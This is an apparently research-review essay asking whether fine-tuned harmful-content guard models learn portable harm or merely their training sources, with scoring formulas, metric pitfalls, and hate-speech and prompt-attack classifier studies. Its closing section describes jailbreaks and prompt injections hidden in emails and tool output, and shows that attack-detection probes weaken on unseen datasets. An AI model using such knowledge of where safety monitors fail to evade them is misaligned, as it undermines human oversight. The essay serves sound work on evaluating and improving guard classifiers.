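# Does Fine-Tuning a Harmful-Content Classifier Teach It What Is Unsafe, or Only to Recognise Its Training Sources?

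## The question and what would answer it

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether text or an image breaks a set of rules about harm, such as rules against threats, sexual material or instructions for a crime. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's replies. A classifier that labels a prompt, a reply or an image as safe or unsafe is called a guard model. Most guard models today are language models. A developer takes a general-purpose model, called the base model, and trains it further on examples already labelled "safe" or "unsafe" until its answers match the labels. This further training is called supervised fine-tuning.

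The labelled examples usually come from a handful of datasets. Each dataset, or source, has its own origin, style, labelling rules and share of unsafe items. One may contain real conversations with a chatbot, another prompts that researchers wrote to trick a chatbot, and another machine-written sentences about minority groups. A deployed guard model mostly classifies material from outside these sources. Fine-tuning may have taught it to recognise harm in that material too, or may have done little more than fit its scores to the training sources. Either could produce a high test score on new items from those sources.

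### How a language model gives an unsafe score

Meta's Llama Guard is an early and much-copied example. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started from prompts that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness and had a Llama model write replies. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning and self-harm. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a random three quarters of this data and kept the rest as the test set. The model's input contains the category definitions, a statement of whose message to judge, the conversation and the required output format. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe".

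Other developers have followed the recipe with other base models. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists Mistral 7B as the base model for WildGuard, Llama 3.1 8B for Llama Guard 3, and Llama Guard for Aegis-Guard, so a base model may already be a guard model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes plain supervised fine-tuning of the instruction-following Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million samples.

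The written verdict hides a finer measurement. Before it writes anything, a language model computes a number, the logit, for every token (word or word fragment) that might come next. Call the logit of "unsafe" u and the logit of "safe" s. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the pair into a probability:

p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The log-odds of the score p equal the "unsafe" logit u minus the "safe" logit s: log(p / (1 − p)) = u − s. If u exceeds s by 2, the item's score is 0.88. The verdict is "unsafe" if p reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

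The formula doesn't require fine-tuning. Any model that can read an instruction has a u and an s, and other pairs of answers work too. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ask for 1 or 0, and Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asks for option A or option B. The scores from untuned models are often respectable, though lopsided, so a guard usually has some ability to separate harmful from benign content before it is fine-tuned. On seven benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, Hu found that Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) scored an untuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from its token probabilities, and its best results came close to those of Llama Guard 3.

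The method used to score the base model can affect how much fine-tuning appears to achieve. Inan and colleagues tried Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning, got only malformed outputs, and recorded its performance as zero. The model had failed to print the right word, but comparing the two logits would still have ranked the items, whether well or badly. *TWGuard* (2026) uses a different method, taking the probability of the word the model wrote if that word is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe". This agrees with the formula above for a fine-tuned guard, which puts nearly all its probability on the two words, but may not for a base model. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.3 and "unsafe" 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.6 over many other words. The two-logit formula gives an unsafe score of 0.25, while the one-minus rule gives 0.7 to an item the model has labelled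 safe. A study that scores its base model this way would overstate what fine-tuning achieved.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, adjusts a set of small added matrices instead. For a guard that answers in one word, the loss on an example is the cross-entropy on the label, −log P(correct word). Martin and Roger train on this loss and exclude every other token in the text from it.

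The loss splits into two parts. Let M be the total probability that the model puts on "safe" and "unsafe" together, and let y be 1 for an unsafe item and 0 for a safe one. Then

loss = −log M − [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The term in M falls as the model learns to answer in the required format, which is unrelated to harm. The bracketed term is the ordinary loss for a two-way classifier. For an unsafe item, the loss is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 2.30 at 0.1. The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds is p − y, so each training step pushes u − s up on unsafe items and down on safe ones, in proportion to the error. Because all items share the same weights, the step also changes u − s for every other item that resembles the example in whatever respect the model has learned to detect.

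Harm does not appear in the formula. Any feature that predicts the label in the training sources will lower the loss, and a feature that does so without a lasting link to harm is a shortcut. An item's source can be a shortcut whenever the sources differ in their share of unsafe items. If the model can recognise the source, it can raise or lower its log-odds for all items from that source by the same amount. The shift that minimises the loss makes p − y average zero over the source, so the mean score equals the source's share of unsafe items. The model can lower the loss this way without distinguishing between any two items within the source.

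Developers know about the problem and try to prevent it. The Qwen Team found in preliminary experiments that doubling the proportion of safe examples made their model more permissive, moving borderline test items from unsafe to safe. They also generated matched prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to rely on phrasing. Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some of Llama Guard's training inputs and relabelled those examples "safe", so that the model had to use the written categories to lower its loss. Whether such measures are enough has to be tested.

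### Two hypotheses and four measurements

The portable-harm hypothesis is that fine-tuning improves the model's ability to recognise what makes content harmful. If so, performance should rise both on unseen items from the training sources and on held-out benchmarks, which are test sets from sources not used in training. The source-fitting hypothesis is that fine-tuning only adapts the model's scores to the training datasets, in which case performance should rise on the training sources but stay level or fall on held-out benchmarks.

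A training run can do some of both. Martin and Roger report a mixture in one line of experiments. A model trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks recovered 75% of the improvement that direct training gave on a different task, spotting dangerous actions by AI agents. But when the model was given the same cyber data and told to decide whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered correctly before. Portability can also appear as faster learning rather than an immediately better score. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard further on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, it needed 20% of the training data to perform about as well as Llama 2 7B did with all of it.

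To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter needs four scores: those of the base model and the fine-tuned model, each on unseen items from the training sources and on held-out benchmarks. These give the gain from fine-tuning (fine-tuned minus base) on each kind of test. Published work often has only half of these scores. *SecureBreak* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on its dataset raised Mistral 7B from 62.84 to 83.24 on an evaluation subset of the same dataset, a gain that both hypotheses predict. The original Llama Guard evaluation has fine-tuned scores on both kinds of test but no usable base scores. The fine-tuned model scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set, 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat (the measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, explained below). Without usable base scores, this decline can't be attributed to source fitting, because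 nobody can tell whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the ToxicChat score.

The base row matters more here than in older work on machine learning. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested X-ray classifiers at hospitals that had not supplied the training images, found that they lost half of their predictive performance, and inferred that they relied on features peculiar to the original sources. Such a drop is informative when a classifier knew nothing about the disease before training, because its initial performance is roughly chance. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about violence and fraud before fine-tuning, so its initial performance on a held-out benchmark could be at any level. Base transfer, the base model's performance on held-out benchmarks, is therefore a result in itself, and it may also affect how much performance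 a model can lose when fine-tuned.

A study that reports all four numbers can still be inconclusive. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on examples of unsafe behaviour by AI agents and found improvements both on its own test and on R-Judge, a separate benchmark with a different distribution of prompts, as the portable-harm hypothesis predicts. However, R-Judge also concerns agents, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that type of record. A single held-out benchmark also covers little of the data outside the training sources. Designs that leave out each training dataset in turn cover more.

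The comparison is fair only if the base and fine-tuned models get the same instruction and readout. Base models can be sensitive to trivial details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of error reversed in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A prompt that happens to suit the base model poorly lowers its score and exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning.

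### Thresholds, rankings and pooled scores

Two kinds of measure are in use, and they can move in opposite directions. Some judge the verdicts at a single threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Other metrics depend only on how the scores rank the items. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022), with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each unsafe item, going down the list from the highest score. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes it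 as a simple approximation to AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas in a common form. Draw a threshold t at random from the scores of the unsafe items, and let FPR(t) be the share of safe items that score above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(safe) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

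where E denotes the average over t. AUROC charges the same price for a misplaced pair of neighbours anywhere in the ranking. AUPRC charges more near the top, where few items score above the threshold, and it depends on how common unsafe items are. A random classifier's average precision is simply the unsafe share. That share was about 48% among Llama Guard's own labelled prompts and is much smaller in ToxicChat, which consists mostly of harmless conversation, so 0.945 and 0.626 do not sit on the same scale to begin with.

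F1 has the same weakness. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.90 on a test set that is half unsafe, but 0.64 on one that is a tenth unsafe. Many studies report F1 anyway because, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) explains, commercial moderation services often return a verdict without a score, and items can't be ranked from verdicts alone. The unsafe share can't explain why a classifier's F1 on one fixed benchmark changes after fine-tuning, but it can explain why F1 differs between benchmarks.

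Whether a change counts as a loss depends on the measure. If fine-tuning lowers every score on a benchmark by the same amount, recall falls and F1 probably falls with it, but the order of the items is unchanged and so is the AUROC. Lowering the threshold by that amount restores the original classifications. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also leaves ranking measures unchanged. Hu divided each model's log-odds by a fitted constant and cut calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ordering of items by confidence. If fine-tuning instead moves safe items above unsafe ones, no threshold can recover the lost information. Published guards can also place differently on the two kinds of measure. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard has the best average AUPRC of the models it compares,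 yet trails another guard in F1 on two sets of prompts. A fall in F1 on a held-out benchmark may therefore be fixable with a new threshold or may reflect a worse ranking, and F1 alone cannot distinguish the two.

AUROC can also mislead when an experimenter pools items from several sources before computing it. For example, suppose there are two sources with two items each.

| Source and label | Score | Score after lowering Y by 0.4 |
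|---|---|---|
| X, safe | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X, unsafe | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y, safe | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Y, unsafe | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The unsafe item scores higher than the safe one within X and within Y, so each source taken alone has an AUROC of 1. The pool contains four pairs of one unsafe and one safe item. Three are in the right order, but the unsafe item from X scores 0.4 and the safe item from Y scores 0.6, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Lowering both Y scores by 0.4 puts all four pairs in the right order and raises the pooled AUROC to 1. The model is no better at telling safe from unsafe within either source. It has only learned to recognise items from Y and lower their scores, which reduces the training loss when the sources differ in this way.

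The effect grows with the number of sources. If k sources each contribute the same numbers of safe and unsafe items, only one in k safe–unsafe pairs comes from a single source. With ten sources, 90% of the pairs that determine the pooled AUROC are comparisons across sources. A model can also do well without being able to tell safe from unsafe items within any source. Suppose X and Y are equally large, but X is 10% unsafe and Y is 90% unsafe. A classifier that gives every Y item one score and every X item a lower one reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

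Aligning scores across sources is useful to an operator who applies a single threshold to all traffic and needs scores to mean the same thing everywhere. But the adjustment for Y does not help on a source the model has never seen, and it may do harm if that source resembles Y. It is safer to compute AUROC within each benchmark and then average, or at least to check that pooled and separate results agree, as Hu did when testing whether confidence scores could identify items that need human review. Pooled average precision needs the same care. McDermott and colleagues prove that, when one subgroup has few enough positive items and well-calibrated scores, the correction that raises AUPRC the most lies within the other subgroup. In a pool of datasets, that other subgroup can be the sources with the highest share of unsafe items.

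### Sources that disagree about what is unsafe

Suppose a study has all four numbers, with AUROC computed separately for each benchmark, and finds that AUROC falls on a held-out benchmark. The model may have become worse at recognising harm, or it may have learned, quite accurately, a definition of harm that the held-out benchmark's annotators did not share.

Such differences are common, and many of them are deliberate. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines eight benchmarks and explains why their labels conflict. The benchmarks differ in what the annotators judged. BeaverTails annotators judged the question and answer together, so a request for help with a crime counts as safe if the answer is a refusal. WildGuard labels the prompt and response separately, and would label the same request a harmful prompt. The benchmarks also differ in purpose. HarmBench tests whether an attack has extracted a clear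 instance of a forbidden behaviour, while XSTest tests for over-flagging, using harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer. Some items are also hard to judge, and the BeaverTails annotators agreed with one another on the basic safety label 81.68% of the time.

A guard can also miss harmful items because its policy, the written rules that define what counts as unsafe, is narrower than the benchmark's. Hu reports that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items across six benchmarks, and notes that its policy covers only four types of harm. Many of those misses are correct under ShieldGemma's own policy.

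Two policies can also cover the same subjects but differ in strictness. The Qwen Team gave Qwen3Guard a middle label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On the Aegis benchmark, the 8B model's F1 is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Switching modes leaves the weights unchanged but moves F1 by 12 to 15 points, in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Fine-tuning that moved a model from one convention towards the other could produce an equally large apparent gain or loss.

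Ding and colleagues isolate the effect of strictness by giving the same items three sets of labels. Annotators placed each item on a five-step scale of severity, and the unsafe class begins at the second step under the strict rule, the third under the moderate rule and the fourth under the loose rule. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts falls from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one, even with a new threshold for each. Ding and colleagues read this as brittleness, but some of the fall occurs because the unsafe share drops from a half to a quarter as the rule loosens. If a model had precision and recall of 0.83 under the strict rule and kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, its F1 under the loose rule would be about 0.71, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall. Llama Guard 3 scores 66.67 under the strict rule, exactly the score it would get by flagging every item.

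There also seems to be a real effect. A binary label records whether an item is above the line, but not how far above. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on safe and unsafe labels alone, its average F1 on prompts across the three rules was 64.3; supervised fine-tuning on graded severity scores raised this to 77.9. A guard trained on one line may therefore rank items on the same side of it poorly. This will lower its AUROC on a stricter or looser benchmark, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

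Telling the model which definition applies is a partial remedy. Llama Guard's AUPRC on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. So a little of the shortfall on that benchmark came from differing definitions. Errors that remain when the definition is in the prompt are harder to blame on such differences. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the general model Llama 4 and a Llama Guard model from the same family the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which explicitly defines rude speech and graphic media. Llama 4 flagged targeted insults and profanity as the policy required, but Llama Guard often classified them as safe. The two models are not a strict before-and-after pair, but we would expect this result if fine-tuning had fixed a particular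 idea of harm in the model and left it less able to adopt another.

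## Hate-speech detectors moved from one dataset to another

Researchers met this problem in hate-speech detection before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot to flag harmful content. From about 2018, several groups took detectors that did well on unseen posts from their own training dataset and tested them on datasets of abusive posts that others had collected. Scores fell almost everywhere, and *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) gives the most common fall as 20 to 40 points of macro-averaged F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a detector that has learned nothing still scores well above zero. For example, if a tenth of the posts are abusive, a detector that never flags anything scores 47 out of 100.

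### One classifier on six datasets

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained FastText, a small and fast text classifier, separately on six public datasets, after reducing each dataset's labels to "abusive" and "not abusive". They tested each classifier on all six datasets, using unseen items from the dataset it was trained on. The last column below gives the average result of the five classifiers trained on other datasets.

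| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Best of five trained elsewhere | Average of those five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 88.2 | 84.7 | 68.4 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 87.3 | 85.8 | 68.3 |
| Razavi (mixed) | 83.3 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 80.5 | 64.8 | 61.6 |
| Warner (mixed) | 71.8 | 66.1 | 61.5 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 70.4 | 62.5 | 58.5 |

Across the six datasets, the average score falls from 80 to 63. But a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments in Kaggle scored only 1.5 points less on Founta's tweets than one trained on Founta itself, and in the reverse direction the gap was 3.5 points. So even a simple model could learn something that still worked on another website, possibly mostly a vocabulary of insults. About three quarters of the abusive posts in these two datasets contain a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 44% in Waseem and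 33% in Kumar, where more of the abuse consists of stereotypes, jokes or sarcasm.

### Topics, authors and copies

Abuse is rare on social media (Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate of at most about 3% of tweets), so dataset builders have to search for it. Those who built the Kaggle, Founta and Razavi datasets began with a random sample and added posts likely to be abusive, while those who built the other three chose search words or topics from the start. The Waseem dataset, then the most widely used, contains many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with abuse in it.

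Wiegand and colleagues tested how much a classifier relied on these shortcut words. They ran the classifier trained on the Waseem dataset on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. Deleting 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the in-domain score from 80.5 to 74.7, and deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Neither figure measures the whole effect, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words.

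Authorship was another shortcut. In the Waseem dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising those accounts' style and favourite subjects.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-ran two neural-network detectors, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar, that had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 on this dataset. They reproduced both scores but found that each pipeline had let test data into training. The first had used the labelled test tweets when learning its word representations. The second had made three copies of every hateful tweet before splitting the data. If 85% of the copies go into training, about 98% of the hateful tweets in the test set also have a copy there. Correcting these errors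 lowered the scores by 20 and 15 points, and harder tests lowered them far more.

| Test (macro-F1) | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test data kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Same dataset, authors absent from training | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Another dataset, HatEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The third row is the most informative because only the tweet authors differ from the second row, while the labelling rules and search terms stay the same. The detectors still do no better than on a different dataset, catching 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets by unfamiliar authors.

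Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset by capping each author at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from a second dataset. When they tested on HatEval again, F1 on the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one detector and 62 for the other. Most of this rise came from the detectors flagging tweets more readily. Flagging every tweet in HatEval would give an F1 of 59. The average of recall on hateful tweets and recall on harmless tweets, which is 50 for random guessing, went from 54.2 to 53.4 for the first detector and from 53.3 to 59.9 for the second, so only the second became better at telling the classes apart. The repair also introduced a new shortcut, because every tweet from the added source was hateful and these tweets made up half of the hateful class. A model could classify them correctly by recognising their source.

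Some of the fall on HatEval reflects label disagreement rather than poor learning. In their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) compared the annotation guidelines. Waseem's annotators could mark a tweet as hateful for a sexist or racial slur, while HatEval's counted only hatred of women or immigrants and excluded merely offensive language. In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) trained four kinds of classifier on each of nine datasets and tested them on the others. The classifiers transferred better between datasets for broad labels such as "toxic" and "offensive" than for "hate speech". Yin and Zubiaga attribute this difference to disagreement about what hate speech is.

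More data from the same source did not seem to help much once researchers controlled for other factors, but a better starting model did. In one set of experiments on four datasets, BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for classification, lost between 2 and 30 points when moved to another dataset, whereas older networks had often lost over 30. BERT cannot classify anything until a new output layer is trained, so it is hard to determine what it had learned before fine-tuning. These studies therefore compare fine-tuned scores only with each other, with no base score for comparison.

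### Thirty-six datasets and one model

One remedy is to train on many datasets together, so that no single topic or author predicts the label throughout. In 2018 Waseem, Thorne and Bingel built a network with shared layers and a separate final classifier for each dataset, and Yin and Zubiaga report that it clearly outperformed pooling the data. Separate classifiers allow the datasets to use different definitions of the labels, but a new dataset has no classifier of its own. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) pooled thirteen English datasets with binary labels and still found deficiencies in generalisation across datasets. A model that follows instructions can avoid the need for separate classifiers, because a developer can put each dataset's question into words.

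In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned 36 English datasets into about 650,000 questions and answers covering 61 tasks. In a typical task, the model answers yes or no to whether a text should be classified as hateful. In others, it chooses a category, picks out the toxic words or rewrites a rude sentence politely. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, using LoRA on a compressed copy of its weights, and named the result HIPPO.

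The evaluation covers 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. For each of the nine, the researchers also trained a model on everything except that dataset, and they ran the untrained Qwen model on the same prompts. All three scores in each row of the table below come from the same test items, so differences in difficulty between datasets don't affect comparisons within a row. Most scores are macro-F1, and the last two columns show differences between the other columns.

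| Task | Untrained | Dataset left out | Full training | Left out minus untrained | Full minus left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18-A: misogynistic? | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | +18.6 | +2.6 |
| AMI18-B: type and target | 41.6 | 42.1 | 73.4 | +0.5 | +31.3 |
| EDOS-A: sexist? | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | +9.3 | +7.7 |
| EDOS-B: type of sexism | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 | +5.5 | +27.8 |
| EDOS-C: finer type | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 | +7.4 | +24.2 |
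| HASOC19-A: hateful or offensive? | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | −1.2 | +6.4 |
| HASOC19-B: type of abuse | 31.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 | +20.8 | +6.5 |
| HASOC19-C: targeted? | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 | −19.4 | +8.8 |
| HatEval19-A: hateful? | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | −5.6 | +4.3 |
| HatEval19-B: two questions, one on targeting | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 | −4.0 | +50.7 |
| HateXplain: hateful, offensive or neither | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 | +13.3 | +9.4 |
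| Jigsaw: types of toxicity | 59.2 | 70.1 | 80.7 | +10.9 | +10.6 |
| OffensEval20-A: offensive? | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | +8.0 | +4.0 |
| OffensEval20-B: targeted? | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| OffensEval20-C: type of target | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 | +26.8 | +0.5 |
| ParaDetox: polite rewriting | 48.0 | 46.4 | 64.8 | −1.6 | +18.4 |
| ToxicSpans: finding toxic words | 22.1 | 42.3 | 64.3 | +20.2 | +22.0 |
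| Average | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | +6.0 | +13.9 |

Training on the other datasets gave better results than the untrained model on 11 tasks and worse results on six. The average gain was 19.9 points when training included the tested dataset and 6.0 points, about 30% as much, when it was left out.

That share understates how much a guard could carry over, because some tasks depend on categories that only one dataset uses. Edman and colleagues mark six tasks that have no counterpart, or only a partial one, elsewhere in the training data: AMI18-B, EDOS-B, EDOS-C, HatEval19-B, Jigsaw and ParaDetox. Including a task's own dataset in training adds 27 points on average for these six, against 7 for the other eleven. For example, even a model that recognised harm very well could not predict from that alone where the EDOS annotators drew the line between "derogation" and "animosity".

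The five yes-or-no decisions about whether a text is misogynistic, sexist, hateful or offensive are closer to what a guard model does. On these, the average score is 67.4 for the untrained model, 73.2 after training with the tested dataset left out, and 78.2 after full training, so slightly more than half of the gain carries over. With their own data left out, AMI18, EDOS and OffensEval20 still improve by 8 to 19 points, but HASOC19 drops slightly and HatEval19 loses 5.6. The two detectors in the Arango experiments had also failed on HatEval19 in 2019. Full training, which includes HatEval19's own training tweets, still leaves the score at 56.8, below the untrained model's 58.1. That suggests a mismatch between the dataset's training and test tweets.

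Three of the six falls are on tasks that ask whether abuse has a target. HatEval's guidelines count only an individual as a target, whereas HASOC's also count groups, so a model trained on the other datasets learns the wrong convention for HatEval. Adding HatEval's examples to the training data produces the largest jump in the table. Targeted posts make up 51% of the training examples in HatEval, compared with 85% in HASOC and 88% in OffensEval. Even after full training, the model scores 11 points below where it started on HASOC19-C and 7 points below on OffensEval20-B. The prompts contain no definitions, so a model that has learned several conventions can infer which one applies only from the text or the category names.

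Edman and colleagues also fine-tuned separate models on single datasets, and these average 68.0 on their own test sets. Training on all the other datasets instead gives an average of 56.4. Adding the other datasets to a dataset's own examples raises the average by 2.3 points, while adding its own examples to the others raises it by 13.9. The gap is much smaller on the five yes-or-no decisions, where training on a dataset's own examples gives 77.0 and training on the others gives 73.2.

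The held-out gain also depends on how well the model was prompted before fine-tuning. Edman and colleagues acknowledge that their zero-shot prompts, which contain instructions but no worked examples, are probably not the best available. They wrote the prompts by hand, did not optimise them, and left out the datasets' definitions because many were unavailable. They tried adding examples, without success, and accepted answers with small variations, such as "Yes." for "yes". They argue that finding the best prompt for each task would probably take longer than fine-tuning. That may be a good reason to fine-tune, but it does not show whether fine-tuning taught the model anything it could not already do.

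Macro-F1 adds to the doubt because it cannot separate a better ranking from a better threshold. Better wording or a better threshold seems unlikely to explain the 18.6-point gain on AMI18-A, but could explain the average held-out gain of 5.8 points on the five yes-or-no decisions. GPT-5 mini, prompted without fine-tuning, averages 74.6 on those decisions, slightly above the models trained without the dataset they were tested on.

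### Optimised prompts at GermEval 2026

One recent comparison is fairer to prompting. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that came first on all four subtasks of the 2026 round of GermEval, a series of competitions on German text. That round used tweets from a right-wing extremist network. For each of five language models, the team had a 128-billion-parameter Mistral model propose prompts, scored them on small samples of training tweets, and kept the best. They then fine-tuned the same five models.

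Every model scored higher on every subtask with fine-tuning. For the 128-billion-parameter model, macro-F1 rose from 79 to 87 on calls to action, from 35 to 71 on attacks on the democratic order, from 36 to 59 on violence and from 71 to 84 on criminal defamation. Its average gain across the four was about 20 points.

Steigerwald and colleagues divided one collection of tweets into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. All the tweets came from the same extremist network and were labelled under the same annotation scheme, so fine-tuning should improve results whether the classifier learns what is unsafe or only learns to recognise its source. The test therefore cannot show whether the improvement would carry over to another dataset. The researchers warn that neither their systems nor their class boundaries transfer to another platform, language or legal framework without renewed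 validation.

Some of what the models learned from fine-tuning was specific to the dataset, such as how rare some classes are. Of 16,431 tweets annotated for violence, only 27 glorify it. A model that wrongly put 1% of the rest into that class would produce about 160 false alarms. The prompt search used samples with equal numbers from each class, where such errors have little effect, while the fine-tuned models trained on data much closer to the real proportions. Fine-tuning also brought the models almost level. On calls to action, their prompted scores range from 34 to 79, but their best fine-tuned scores all lie between 85.8 and 86.8. That is what one would expect if the labelled tweets mostly determined how high a model could score.

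### Whether breadth is the cure

One could argue from the HIPPO results that the old detectors failed because their training was narrow. This is plausible because football words and the style of three Twitter accounts predict hatred in one dataset but not in 35 others, so broad training should weaken such shortcuts. Edman and colleagues take their held-out gains as evidence that their model can generalise to new tasks in a way that BERT-style specialists cannot, and the improvement on 11 of 17 tasks at least partly supports this.

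But HIPPO differs from the old detectors in both its base model and the breadth of its training data. To separate the two effects, someone would have to fine-tune the same Qwen model on a single dataset and test it on the others. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned models on single datasets but report their scores only on the matching test sets. In the earlier studies, BERT's scores fell less when it was moved to another dataset, which suggests that a model's general knowledge of language accounts for some of the difference.

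Leaving out one dataset is also a fairly easy test here, because the remaining datasets still concern hate and abuse, and many come from Twitter, as do most of the nine test datasets. The researchers removed about 25,000 exact duplicates from the training data, but the model has still seen a great deal of similar material. A good held-out score in this setting is weak evidence of how well the model would detect requests for malware or advice on self-harm.

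Edman and colleagues tested a larger change by using the English-trained model in other languages. The fully trained model generally performed worse than the untrained one, both on ordinary classification and on HateCheck, a set of test cases that each isolate one kind of mistake. A version trained on only a thousand examples from each dataset remained competitive with the untrained model on classification and generally did better on HateCheck. Both trained versions drew on the same range of sources, so the loss came from the amount of English training data rather than a lack of variety in it.

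## Prompt classifiers tested on datasets left out of training

Chatbot companies screen prompts for attacks on the model as well as for plainly harmful requests. A jailbreak tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules, often through role-play. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Researchers who build classifiers for these attacks often report an AUROC above 0.99, usually on unseen items from the training sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeated the measurement on whole datasets left out of training, much as Edman and colleagues did for hate speech.

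### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin gathered about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to make a chatbot reveal a secret password, and injections hidden in emails, code and the output of software tools. The benign ones include emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary requests to chatbots. Two of the password datasets share the same system message, so Fomin merged them for testing. Six of the resulting 17 datasets are wholly malicious, five are wholly benign and six are mixed.

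The classifiers are probes, trained on a language model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. In the main experiments, the model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the probe's input is the 4,096 numbers that the model's final layer outputs at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

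Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths of them, tests on the remaining fifth and rotates. Almost every test prompt then has many relatives from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes those relatives:

1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as the Enron emails.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
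4. Return that dataset to the collection and repeat with the next one, until each has had its turn.
5. Compute the accuracy on each dataset, and one AUROC over all the scores together.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. This means that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time with the dataset left out. Across four models, Fomin found a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points between the two procedures.

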